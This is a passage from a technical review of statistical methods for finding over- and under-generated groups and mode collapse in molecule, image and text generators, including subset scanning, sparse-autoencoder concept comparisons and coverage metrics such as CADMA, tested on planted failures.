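A search through many groups will find an apparent excess even in random data. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 molecules, half of them labelled "generated" at random, and each of the six properties has five equally full bins. Pairing a bin of one property with a bin of another gives 375 combinations, each containing about 40 molecules. The chance that at least 30 of a given 40 are labelled generated is about 0.1%. Yet if the combinations were independent, at least one of the 375 would contain at least 30 such molecules in about a third of these pools, and the scan also considers hundreds of millions of other groups.

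An ordinary significance test assumes that the researcher chose the group before looking at the data, so it would greatly overstate the evidence for the winner of a search. A randomisation test takes the search into account. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, describe one for a scan that, like GFA, can use the same expected rate for everyone. Applied to a pool of molecules, it would have these steps:

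1. Shuffle the labels, so that any remaining link between properties and labels is due to chance.
2. Run the complete search on the shuffled pool and record the winning score.
3. Repeat this many times to obtain a distribution of winning scores.
4. Call the original result significant at the 5% level if its score exceeds 95% of them.

The second step must be a complete search, because scoring only the original group on the shuffled labels would not account for having picked that group as the best of many.

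GCPN's group scores so high that a simple calculation can replace the test. By the Chernoff bound, the probability that a group chosen in advance scores s or more by chance is at most e⁻ˢ. Multiplying this by 888 million groups shows that any score above 23.6 is significant at the 5% level, however the search was conducted, and GCPN's score is about 75 times that threshold.

The MPEGO team's results table gives p-values as 0.0, but a p-value from a randomisation test cannot be exactly zero, because the original labels are themselves one possible arrangement. The smallest possible value is 0.01 with 99 shuffles and 0.0001 with 9,999, and a printed 0.0 does not distinguish between the two. The bound shows that this doesn't matter for GCPN, but it could matter for a weaker result.

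A significant skew can also be small. In a pool of 20,000, a group of 10,000 molecules would reach a score of 23.6 if only 53.4% of them were generated. The odds ratio and the two frequencies are better guides to whether a skew is worth correcting.

Even a real excess tends to look larger than it is, because the search favours groups that chance has exaggerated. When Zhang and Neill set aside half of their data before searching, the groups they found were skewed in the same direction in the other half, but less strongly. Researchers who study generators can easily make the same check by generating new molecules and measuring how many fall into the group the scan found.

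### Other generators and a weak result

The other eleven scans included GraphAF, which also builds molecules step by step. Some involved MOSES, a public benchmark for molecule generators, or a source called CIRCA. Some compared two generators with each other instead of comparing a generator with training data.

One scan found a weaker skew than GCPN's, with 56.1% of the highest-scoring group carrying the label 1, compared with an expected 50%, and an odds ratio of 1.85. The formula gives a score of 4.43, but the published score is 2.43. These figures are consistent with a group of about 600 samples from a pool of 1,000, containing roughly 68% of one set and 53% of the other.

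The low score makes this difference look weaker than it is. The expected share of 50% is calculated from the whole pool, and this group makes up 60% of that pool, which limits how far its share can move from 50%. Even if the group contained all 500 samples with the label 1, its share would be only 83%. If the researchers had chosen the group in advance, a difference of 15 percentage points between two sets of 500 would have been well outside the margin of error of about 6 points. But the search selected this group because it had the highest score, which makes the evidence harder to judge. The score is far below the threshold of 23.6, but that threshold is deliberately cautious, so only a randomisation test could settle the question.

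The sample sizes are also uncertain. *Domain-agnostic and Multi-level Evaluation of Generative Models* reports 5,000 samples for each side of the CIRCA comparisons, but the published odds ratios are consistent with 500. With 500 samples, sampling errors would be about three times as large.

### Choosing properties and bins

GFA can find a skew only in the properties the analyst supplies. The scan would miss an overused ring structure that was unrelated to any of the six properties. A group's boundaries can also lie only at the edges of bins, so GCPN's behaviour does not necessarily change at a weight of 258.1. Most of the excess could lie well below it. Finer bins would locate the excess more precisely, but each would contain fewer molecules and the search would be larger.

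The shortcut also ignores the order of the bins, so the group it selects may not cover a continuous range. One group that Zhang and Neill found consisted of women charged with minor offences whose risk scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. The model predicted that 38% of them would reoffend, and 21% did. The result was statistically significant, but it is hard to see why the group should include scores of 3 and 6 but not 4 and 5. GCPN's group is easier to interpret because it covers one continuous range of each property.

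Supplying every available property would make the results depend less on the analyst's choice, but it would also slow the search and lengthen the descriptions. Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues (2022), in *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups*, proposed a program that selects features before the scan. It calculates a rescaled odds ratio for every value of every feature and favours features in which a few values stand out. In an insurance claims dataset with 109 features, the scan ran 16 times faster with 18.3% of the features and still found nearly the same records.

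This kind of selection judges each feature separately, which is a weakness when scanning generators. In the invented pool with four types of molecule, 45% of light molecules and 55% of heavy ones are generated, as are 45% of water-soluble molecules and 55% of fat-soluble ones. Neither property stands out alone, so the program might discard both, even though 90% of the heavy, fat-soluble molecules are generated. The insurance result shows that selection can work well when the strongest groups are also partly detectable from single features.

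### More than one group, in both directions

Each scan returns only its highest-scoring group. To look for others, a researcher can remove that group's molecules from the pool and scan again, but this changes the meaning of "over-generated". Removing the light, fat-soluble molecules from GCPN's pool lowers the expected share from 50% to 36.3%. A group with a generated share of 45% would then count as over-generated, although GCPN produces it less often than it occurs in ZINC. Keeping the expected share at 50% avoids this confusion but finds fewer groups.

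The published results list only over-generated groups, though a chemist may care more about what a generator fails to produce. The same method can find under-generated groups if q is less than 1 or the two labels are swapped, and AIF360 has a setting for the direction of the search. GCPN's table shows that molecules outside the highest-scoring group are too rare on average, but some kinds could be missing entirely while others occur at the right rate.

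Whether a departure from the training data is a fault depends on the model's purpose. A generator that matched ZINC perfectly would be of limited use to a chemist who wanted something new, and GCPN's tendency to over-generate light, fat-soluble molecules might be useful to a chemist looking for them. The same tendency would be a serious defect in a model meant to represent the whole range of known compounds.

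Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, treated departures from the usual output as a possible sign of creativity. They modified image generators by switching on normally inactive neurons, then scanned the networks' internal activity for groups of images with unusual patterns. Ten volunteers looked at three sets of eleven images that the scan had helped to select, and on average a majority judged 78% of the images creative. The study is small, but it suggests that people value outputs that a scan marks as abnormal.

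The same experiments illustrate the advantage of examining outputs in groups. In a test with generated images of handwritten digits, the researchers measured how well the scan distinguished sets with creative images from sets without them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scan scored 0.972 even when only 10% of the images in a set were creative, compared with 0.531 when it examined images one at a time.

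Other researchers do not appear to have adopted GFA, although related scans of generated content predate it. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) used one to detect artificial images by searching for a set that produces unusual activity in the same parts of a neural network. These scans do not require a list of properties, so they avoid GFA's dependence on the analyst's choices. However, they return sets of images and artificial neurons instead of a description such as "light and fat-soluble", so someone still has to work out from the images what they have in common.

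## Comparing 32,000 visual concepts in real and generated images

Object counts and molecule scans both depend on a list of features that people wrote in advance. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a neural network to learn 32,000 visual concepts from photographs, such as palm trees and the shadow under an animal. The paper uses these concepts to compare real images with images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky.

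### Learning the list

The images first pass through DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, which computes an embedding for each small patch of an image. No single number in the embedding stands for "wood" or "shadow", because each number contributes to many visual properties at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that separates the mixture:

1. An encoder turns the embedding into 32,000 activations, one for each concept. An activation is zero if the concept is absent, and grows with the strength of its presence.
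2. The network keeps the five largest activations and sets the others to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining activation by that concept's direction, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as the embedding, and adds up the results.

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions until the sum is as close as possible to the original embedding. A patch of table with a shadow across it might become 3 × wood + 1.5 × shadow. Because each patch can use only five concepts, the network reconstructs embeddings best when its directions describe things that recur, many of which a person would recognise.

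The concepts don't come with names, so Bohacek and colleagues named their examples by looking at the images that activated each concept most. They also tried to automate the naming with ChatGPT-4o. Given a photograph of a ring with a heatmap over the wooden background, it described the ring, but it named the wood correctly once they masked the rest of the picture.

A learned list of concepts is of little use if retraining produces a different one. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained standard sparse autoencoders four times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. They paired each concept from one run with its best available match in another and averaged the cosine similarities. For DINOv2, the average was 0.54, while identical lists would score 1. Many sets of directions can reconstruct the embeddings almost equally well, so the set a run finds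 depends largely on its starting values.

Their archetypal variant requires every direction to be a weighted average of embeddings from real images, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This leaves fewer solutions because it excludes directions that help reconstruct the embeddings but resemble nothing in the data. Bohacek and colleagues chose a relaxed version, which allows small departures from these averages. In Fel and colleagues' tests with 2,000 concepts, the relaxed version raised the stability to 0.93 and reconstructed the embeddings almost as accurately as the standard type. A list of 32,000 concepts could be less stable.

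### One generated image per caption

The comparison has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 captioned images at random from a filtered release of LAION-5B, a collection of web images that supplied at least part of the training data for all four generators.
2. Give every caption to each generator and keep one image per caption.
3. Compute the 32,000 activations for every real and generated image.
4. For each concept, compare the mean activation in the two sets.

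Using the same captions for the real and generated images avoids the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found between short prompts and detailed training captions. However, the comparison then measures skew only when the generator is given web captions. Many of these captions are product descriptions, which differ from what people type into an image generator, so a concept could be equally common in the real and generated images here and still be far too common in the pictures that users receive. With only one generated image per caption, the comparison also can't show whether a generator would produce nearly the same picture again from the same caption.

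The score for a concept is

score = σ(mean activation in generated images − mean activation in real images)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the sigmoid function, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means no difference. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. These thresholds correspond to differences of about −2.2 and +2.2. For their histograms they also used a sigmoid "temperature" of 0.8, which would normally move the cut-offs to about ±1.76.

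The second form of the equation contradicts the first. It divides the concept's probability in the generated images by the sum of its probabilities in both sets, but defines these probabilities so that they fall as activation rises. A concept with more activation in the generated images would then score below 0.5. This convention comes from physics, where high-energy states are improbable, but high activation in a sparse autoencoder means that the concept is present. Only the first form fits the paper's interpretation of the results, in which a low score means that a concept is missing.

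### Activation is not frequency

Even with the right sign, the score mixes how often a concept appears with how strongly it activates. Three invented concepts show the effect.

| Concept | Real images | Generated images | Difference in means | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common but stronger | 10% of images, activation 10 | 10% of images, activation 40 | +3 | 0.95 |
| Four times as common but weaker | 10% of images, activation 10 | 40% of images, activation 2.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
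| Rare, then dropped | 1% of images, activation 10 | none | −0.1 | 0.48 |

The first concept would count as exaggerated even though its frequency is unchanged. A similar effect may explain one of the published examples, the shadow under an animal. The generated shadows were nearly solid black, so the high score could reflect darker shadows as well as more of them.

The last row matters more for finding dropped modes. Activations are never negative, so a concept's mean activation can fall by at most its value in the real images. If a concept appears in 1% of the real images, its complete disappearance would lower the score to 0.1 only if its activation in those images averaged about 220. Bird feeders probably appear in less than 1% of web images, yet they count as suppressed in Kandinsky. Either some activations are very large, perhaps because they are summed over all the patches in an image,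 or the published scores include a rescaling that is missing from the formula.

It would be easier to interpret a frequency, meaning the share of images in each set that score above a threshold at which the concept counts as present. An odds ratio could be calculated directly from these shares.

### Suppressed and exaggerated concepts

All four generators suppressed some concepts and exaggerated others. All four suppressed white areas on documents, even when the caption explicitly specified them. Other gaps were specific to one generator. Kandinsky left out pans, which the other three drew correctly, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 had trouble with glossy DVD discs. Exaggerated concepts included palm trees and wooden background textures. Bohacek and colleagues looked for a concept that only one generator exaggerated and found no clear example.

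| Generator | Skewness of the scores | Correlation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.40 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | −0.54 | 0.82 |
| PixArt | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Kandinsky | −0.23 | 0.46 |

Skewness measures the asymmetry of a distribution, and a negative value usually means a longer tail on the low side, so the scores suggest that these generators leave concepts out more than they overdo them. Skewness does not give the number of concepts beyond each threshold, though, and Bohacek and colleagues do not report that number. The encoder could also contribute to the asymmetry, because it learned its concepts from real photographs and may respond more weakly to generated images.

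The correlations measure how similarly two generators are skewed. The scores of the two versions of Stable Diffusion, which have similar designs and training, agree closely. The correlation between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt is 0.41, so the scores of one account for only about 17% of the variation in the other's. Even the weaker correlations may be slightly too high, because all four comparisons use the same 10,000 real images. If bird feeders were unusually common in that sample, every generator would appear to under-produce them.

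Bohacek and colleagues tested whether generators could draw a suppressed concept on request. They asked ChatGPT-4o for 50 prompts about bird feeders, generated five images from each, ranked the images by the concept's activation, and then inspected them by eye. Kandinsky generally drew only parts of a bird feeder, such as a holder or a string, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw a complete one. The result was reversed for glossy DVD discs. This is good evidence for these two concepts because people made the final judgement, but it does not show how many other suppressed concepts a generator cannot draw.

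About as many pairs of concepts occurred together in the generated images as in the real ones, but many of the pairs were different. Some of that difference would also appear between two samples of real photographs, since a rare pair can occur in one sample and not the other by chance.

### Rare concepts

Errors tended to be small for concepts that were common in the real images and were larger for rare concepts, especially those with scores below 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that many omissions result from the long tail of the data, the large number of concepts that each occur in very few images. They suggest giving rare examples more weight in training or adding more of them.

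The explanation is plausible, since a generator has fewer examples of a rare concept to learn from, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers counted how often each concept occurred in their sample of 10,000 images, not in the training set of billions. A concept that occurs once in every 10,000 training images would be missing from more than a third of such samples.

Chance could also produce part of the pattern. If the published scores were rescaled to make rare and common concepts comparable, the rare ones would have noisier scores and therefore larger apparent errors, even with a perfect generator. Scoring one set of real photographs against another, as Bau and colleagues did for bedrooms, would show whether rare concepts still had larger errors, but the researchers report no such comparison.

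### Preference training and the distance between pairs

Bohacek and colleagues used the same activations to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a generator on pairs of images where people preferred one over the other. They measured the distance between the activations of each generated image and those of the real image with the same caption. With the DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the median distance was lower and the distances varied less. They interpret this as a closer match to the real distribution.

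By contrast, *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training image generators for high preference scores often narrows their output, for instance to a single style or to overexposed pictures. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) lists Diffusion-DPO, the image version of DPO, among the methods that often collapse onto a few highly rated kinds of image. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that standard DPO preserved less variety among images generated from the same prompt than the paper's new method did, and that the gap widened as training continued.

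These findings need not conflict, because a generator can move closer to the real images in pairwise distance by losing variety. Suppose that 80% of the real photographs captioned "a nurse" show women. A generator that also draws women 80% of the time will match the gender in the paired photograph in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). One that always draws a woman will match it in 80% of cases, so it scores better despite having collapsed. The same reasoning applies to distances between activations, so the DPO result could reflect either a better match or a partial collapse. Generating several images per caption would distinguish the two.

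A very small distance can also be a sign of copying. In the pairs with the smallest distances, Bohacek and colleagues found repeated layouts, such as the same outlines of clothing, and concluded that the generators had memorised templates from the training data. The real images came from a collection used in training, so a generator that reproduced one of them would match it almost perfectly. Confirming that a particular picture was copied would require searching the training set for near-duplicates. Some large distances resulted from captions too vague to determine what the picture should show.

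### Concepts outside the list

A learned list of concepts also has gaps, and they are harder to see than those in a list of named classes. The sparse autoencoder learned its concepts from ImageNet, whose 1.28 million images are mostly photographs of objects and animals, whereas web collections also contain posters, screenshots and diagrams. If DINOv2 or the sparse autoencoder represents something poorly, the analysis will miss a skew in how often the generative model produces it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of sparse autoencoder builds in assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and that these assumptions affect which concepts it can detect.

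A longer list may not solve the problem. Fel and colleagues measured how closely each class in an image classifier matched its nearest concept, and the match generally improved as the list grew to 32,000 concepts. But a longer list has more chances to contain a close match, so this test is biased towards longer lists. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) instead compared learned concepts with human annotations in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* and found that moderate sizes worked best. A very long list may split "palm tree" into several narrow concepts, each with too small a difference between real and generated images to cross a threshold.

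*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the gaps and the reliance on averages. For each concept, it compares the whole distribution of activations in two image sets, so it can detect a concept that has become more common but weaker. To catch differences outside the list, it also trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. It then selects the ten images most characteristic of each set, and language models caption them and summarise the differences.

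The researchers tested the method on real photographs with known differences, such as two sets of dog pictures, one without surfboards and the other without motorcycles. They scored each answer by how similar its wording was to the correct label. The learned concepts averaged 0.55, compared with 0.30 for an earlier method that captions a random sample of images. Combining the concepts with the classifier raised the average to 0.68. The scale is hard to interpret, since "pasture" scored only 0.58 when the label was "horse", even though horses are often photographed in pastures. The test is still useful because the method of comparison can be reused. The four generators that Bohacek and colleagues examined are old by late 2026, so their particular omissions reveal little about current ones.

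### The same idea applied to text

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used learned concepts to analyze the output of language models. They fed each response to a separate "reader" model, whose sparse autoencoder has 65,536 concepts, and counted the share of responses in which each concept was active. This share is a true frequency, unlike the mean activations used for images. They compared it with the share for other models given the same prompts.

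One comparison tested Grok-4 against nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. Based on the learned concepts, Grok-4 appeared to clarify ambiguous questions and invite the user to continue more often than the other models. A language model then checked every response for these habits and found differences of 20 and 46 percentage points. Another comparison involved LLaVA-Next, which was built by training the language model Vicuna-7B to handle images as well. Stray words such as "everybody" and "nobody" appeared 8.6 percentage points more often in its answers than in Vicuna's, a difference few researchers would have thought to check for.

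A sparse autoencoder may not be necessary for this, however. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a version of Jiang and colleagues' method with a simpler one, in which a language model reads pairs of responses, describes the differences and groups the descriptions that recur. The two methods were about equally accurate on new responses, but the sparse autoencoder method's descriptions tended to be narrower. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, it reported an increase in vertical bars and hyphens, while the language model method reported an increase in tables. Only the language model method reported that another model's answers had shrunk from about 496 to 68 text fragments on average.

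Both methods missed a known difference. One model had been tuned to assume that the user was a woman, but the methods could not detect this because the model's answers to the 1,000 test prompts almost never showed it.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are best suited to discovering unknown concepts and may be less effective for working with known ones. On that view, researchers can use a learned list to find candidates, then measure them by simpler means. Kempf and colleagues did this for the Gemini tables when they searched for table formatting and found it in 0.7% of the older version's responses and 13.9% of the newer one's.

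## Testing coverage measures on failures planted by the experimenter

If a measure shows no skew in a real generator, there may be none, or the measure may be unable to detect it. Kempf and colleagues knew their methods had missed something only because they already knew that one model responded as if its user were a woman. To test a measure, other researchers start with samples in which every mode has the right frequency, remove or inflate some modes by a chosen amount, and check whether the measure changes as much as it should.

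Most of these tests evaluate coverage measures, which use embeddings to estimate how much of the real data a generator reproduces. These measures don't need a list of features or concepts, but each returns only one or a few numbers.

### Recall and coverage

Recall draws a neighbourhood around each generated sample. The neighbourhood extends to the sample's k-th nearest generated neighbour, where k is usually a small number such as 3 or 5. Recall is the share of real samples that lie in at least one of these neighbourhoods:

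recall = (number of real samples r with distance(r, f) ≤ radius(f) for some generated sample f) / (number of real samples)

Coverage draws the neighbourhoods around the real samples instead, and each extends to the k-th nearest real neighbour. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated sample:

coverage = (number of real samples r with distance(r, f) ≤ radius(r) for some generated sample f) / (number of real samples)

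*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduced coverage because outliers easily distort recall. A generated sample far from all the others has a huge neighbourhood, which may contain many real samples that the generator can't imitate. Coverage uses neighbourhoods around real samples, which don't depend on the generator, so a bad output can't enlarge them.

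Coverage has a different weakness because it can count one generated sample several times. Each neighbourhood contains k real samples, so nearby neighbourhoods overlap, and a generated sample from the right distribution lies in k of them on average. A few generated samples can therefore make a large region look covered.

The size of this effect follows from a formula in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) for how many generated samples fall in a neighbourhood. Suppose that the real and generated sets are large and equal in size, and that the generator produces one kind of sample at t times its proper rate but makes no other mistake. The coverage of that kind is then approximately

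coverage = 1 − 1/(1 + t)ᵏ

With k = 5, coverage is 0.97 for a kind that appears at its proper rate, still 0.87 at half that rate, and 0.60 at a fifth of it. Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, found an extreme case. Coverage stayed at 1 as they raised a parameter from 0.2 to 1 to change the diversity of the generated samples, then fell to 0 when the parameter was just above 1.

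Salvy and colleagues proposed a corrected measure, ClippedCoverage, that counts the generated samples in each neighbourhood. With k = 5, each sample adds 0.2 to the neighbourhood's score, up to a maximum of 1. A perfect generator would average only about 0.75, because some neighbourhoods would by chance contain fewer than five samples, and extra samples in others wouldn't compensate. If half of the output were noise, the average would be about 0.47.

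To make the scores easier to interpret, they calculated the expected average for every share of noise and used that curve to convert them, so that 0.75 becomes 1 and 0.47 becomes 0.5. A converted score of 0.5 means the generator covers the data as well as a set of half good samples and half noise. The formula also gives 0.47 for a generator that drops half of the modes and doubles its output of the others, so the conversion works for that failure too.

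### Matching samples one to one

*CADMA* (2026), by researchers at Queen Mary University of London and the University of Bedfordshire, prevents the double counting by allowing each generated sample to stand for only one real sample. The method compares equal numbers of real and generated samples in four steps:

1. Draw a neighbourhood around each real sample, as for coverage, but limit its radius to the average radius.
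2. Link every generated sample to each real sample whose neighbourhood contains it.
3. Choose as many links as possible such that no sample, real or generated, has more than one. An exact algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs.
4. Calculate three scores from the number of pairs and the number of samples that have at least one link.

Step 1 sets a limit because unusual real samples also have large neighbourhoods. In one dataset of 50,000 photographs, Salvy and colleagues found four unusual ones, including a very grey ship and a camouflaged cat, whose neighbourhoods each contained more than 10,000 images from a single poor generator.

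The three scores, for N real and N generated samples, are:

capacity-aware coverage = pairs / N

dropping = (real samples with a link − pairs) / N

collapse = (generated samples with a link − pairs) / N

If the neighbourhoods are the same, ordinary coverage is the sum of the first two. To see how they differ, suppose there are two groups, A and B, and each neighbourhood spans exactly its own group.

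| | Real samples | Generated samples | Real samples with a link | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Group B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All four real samples have a generated sample in their neighbourhood, so coverage is 1, even though the generator reversed the proportions of the two groups. Only two pairs are possible, so capacity-aware coverage is 0.5. Two real samples in A have a link but no partner, which gives a dropping score of 0.5. Two generated samples in B also have no partner, which gives a collapse score of 0.5.

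The names of the last two scores are misleading. CADMA's dropping score measures only shortages in regions that the generator still reaches, not absent modes. Its collapse score measures local surpluses, whether or not the output as a whole concentrates on a few modes.

As a result, the dropping score can improve when the generator gets worse. If the one generated sample in A moves to B, A has no generated samples left. Its three real samples no longer have a link, so the dropping score falls from 0.5 to 0. Capacity-aware coverage falls to 0.25 and collapse rises to 0.75. A low dropping score is reassuring only if capacity-aware coverage is high.

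### Moving samples between modes

The CADMA team first tested the scores on artificial data with seven equally common clusters. They gradually moved generated samples from six of the clusters into the seventh, so the correct score fell in a straight line from 1 to 1/7. Halfway through, the six clusters had half their proper number of samples, and the correct score was 4/7, or 0.57, while the formula for ordinary coverage gives 0.89.

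A second test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers split 50,000 photographs into two equal sets and treated one as a generator's output. They replaced photographs from nine classes in that set with photographs from the tenth, so the correct score fell from 1 to 0.1. Because the "generated" images were real photographs, image quality could not affect the result.

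In two further tests, the unwanted samples were outliers. On CIFAR-10, for example, the researchers treated six classes as the real data and replaced photographs in the generated set with photographs from the other four. The table shows how far each measure was from the correct score, on average.

| Measure | Clusters, samples moved | Clusters, outliers added | CIFAR-10, samples moved | CIFAR-10, outliers added | Average |
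|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| ClippedCoverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| CADMA (capacity-aware coverage) | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

There is a large gap in accuracy between the two measures that only check whether a generated sample is present and the two that consider how many there are. CADMA's lead over ClippedCoverage is small, and ClippedCoverage was slightly more accurate in one of the four tests.

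The errors in the table apply only to capacity-aware coverage. The evidence for the other two scores, dropping and collapse, is the shape of their curves. When the researchers moved samples into one class, both scores rose at first, and dropping fell again once the other classes were empty. When they added outliers, dropping rose at first but collapse stayed low, which is correct because the outliers did not add to any of the six real classes. The researchers could also have checked the values of these scores. For instance, both should be 3/7 halfway through the test with seven clusters.

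### Sanity checks on artificial data

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar ran a broader set of tests in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (2025). They collected known failures from earlier papers, added some of their own, and turned each into a simple experiment with a pass mark that a program could check. They ran these experiments on six measures of diversity, including recall and coverage, and six measures of realism. All twelve failed many of the checks, with coverage passing 13 of 30.

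All six diversity measures failed a check called "mode collapse", but the term has yet another meaning here. The real data had two separate clusters, and the generated data had one wide cluster spanning both, which is closer to merging two modes than to overproducing one.

Coverage passed both checks for dropped modes despite its error of about 0.2 in the CADMA tests, because the checks only required a measure to respond eventually to missing modes, not to give an accurate value. In one check, the researchers gradually removed nine of ten clusters at the same time. To pass, a measure had to fall by at least 0.2 overall and by at least 0.1 by the time the removal was 95% complete. Coverage does fall in such a test, but too late. When half of the samples in the nine clusters are gone, its formula gives 0.88, while the correct score would be 0.55.

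All six diversity measures changed with dataset size, many of them even at around 10,000 samples, so scores from datasets of different sizes may not be comparable. All six also failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. Most of them measure distance across all dimensions at once, so the identical dimensions outweigh the difference. Image embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the measures could also miss a skew that affects only a few dimensions.

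One objection to these checks is that real data do not look like artificial clusters. Räisä and colleagues reply that a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but not to trust a measure that passes. ClippedCoverage and CADMA appeared after these checks. Salvy and colleagues report that their measure does well on the checks, though they consider some of the criteria too harsh and one incorrect.

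### What scores for single outputs miss

Researchers often evaluate text generators by scoring each text separately and averaging the results. Two common scores are perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily, and entropy, which is higher when the words within a text are more varied. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, tested these scores by planting an extreme collapse. They selected one predictable passage with a varied vocabulary from a collection of web texts and used 512 copies of it as the set of outputs.

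| Set of 512 texts | Perplexity | Entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different real texts | 25.96 | 4.28 | 0.960 |
| 256 texts, two copies each | 25.94 | 4.27 | 0.887 |
| 64 texts, eight copies each | 25.69 | 4.27 | 0.057 |
| One selected text, 512 copies | 2.46 | 4.42 | 0.004 |
| Most predictable quarter of real texts | 13.43 | 4.18 | 0.934 |
| Real texts with doubled spaces | 14.31 | 3.19 | 0.073 |

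The single repeated text improved both perplexity and entropy. Copying a text does not change its scores, so the average over 512 copies equals the score of one. Larger samples don't help. Jiang, Chen and colleagues proved that, for texts of equal length, a generator that produces at most three different texts can match the average perplexity and entropy of any collection. If each text is a point on a chart with the two scores as axes, the average of all the points lies inside some triangle formed by three of them, so those three texts, in the right proportions, have the same average.

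MAUVE compares the embeddings of a set of generated texts with those of real texts, and a value near 1 means a close match. It detected the collapse to a single repeated text, falling from 0.960 to 0.004. But a low value does not establish a collapse, because doubling the spaces in real texts reduced MAUVE almost as much as repeating 64 texts eight times each. MAUVE can also stay high when the content is skewed. Keeping only the most predictable quarter of the texts barely changed it.

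Counting exact duplicates would catch the repeated passage, but it misses copies that differ even slightly. The researchers also made 512 versions of one article by changing only names and numbers. No two versions were identical, although they shared 986 of their 1,024 text fragments.

Copying from the training data differs from mode collapse, because a generator that copies can still produce every mode at the right frequency. In *Beyond Realism*, Simionescu and Costa (2026) replaced a growing share of a generated dataset with exact copies of training examples. In their default setting, a score for how well real and generated samples mix rose with every increase, while the generated data became less useful as an addition to a classifier's training set, because the classifier had already seen the copied examples. With other types of classifier, usefulness fell less consistently. When they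 instead planted mode collapse, by replacing part of each class with copies of one example, the mixing score and the usefulness score both fell.

CADMA and ClippedCoverage do not detect copying either. A generator that reproduced its training set exactly would have a capacity-aware coverage of 1 when compared with that set.

### From planted failures to real generators

Planted failures are cleaner than real ones. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the remaining samples were real photographs, so no generation errors shifted their embeddings. A real generator's images usually differ slightly from photographs, and whether their embeddings still fall in the right neighbourhoods depends on how large those neighbourhoods are.

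This may explain why measures that agree on planted failures can disagree on real generators. Both teams evaluated publicly released images from generators trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits. On Salvy and colleagues' measure, no generator scored much above 0.4. *CADMA* gives the best one, a diffusion model, a capacity-aware coverage of 0.61. In the planted tests, the two measures had differed from the correct scores by about 0.03 on average. The neighbourhood and sample sizes also differed for the portraits, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the formulas.

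The choice of k is a particular weakness of CADMA. In small neighbourhoods, chance often leaves fewer generated samples than real ones, which lowers the score even for a perfect generator. On CIFAR-10, the score was stable for k between 40 and 80. The CADMA team used 70 for the planted tests but only 20 for the large image generators. The change may have been justified, because one of the datasets had only 25 images in each of 1,000 classes, so a neighbourhood of 70 would have included other classes. But the results for these generators don't include a second set of real images, so readers can't tell how close to 1 a perfect generator would have scored.

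Image quality also affects the coverage of real generators. The CADMA paper compared two settings of the diffusion model DiT-XL-2. The stronger setting makes the model follow the requested class more closely, which improves the images but tends to make them more alike.

| Score | Standard setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-aware coverage | 0.786 | 0.826 |
| Dropping | 0.087 | 0.035 |
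| Collapse | 0.042 | 0.145 |

The first two scores suggest that the stronger setting increased variety, probably because the share of images realistic enough to fall in a real neighbourhood rose from 73% to 93%. Only the collapse score shows the expected concentration. This is a good reason to report several scores, and a warning that capacity-aware coverage does not measure diversity alone.

The embedding adds further uncertainty. Both teams used DINOv2, so their measures, like Bohacek and colleagues' concept analysis, miss differences that this network represents poorly. The tests with planted failures reveal little about this problem, because CIFAR-10's ten classes, such as ships and horses, are easy to tell apart. Salvy and colleagues describe the choice of embedding as an open question.

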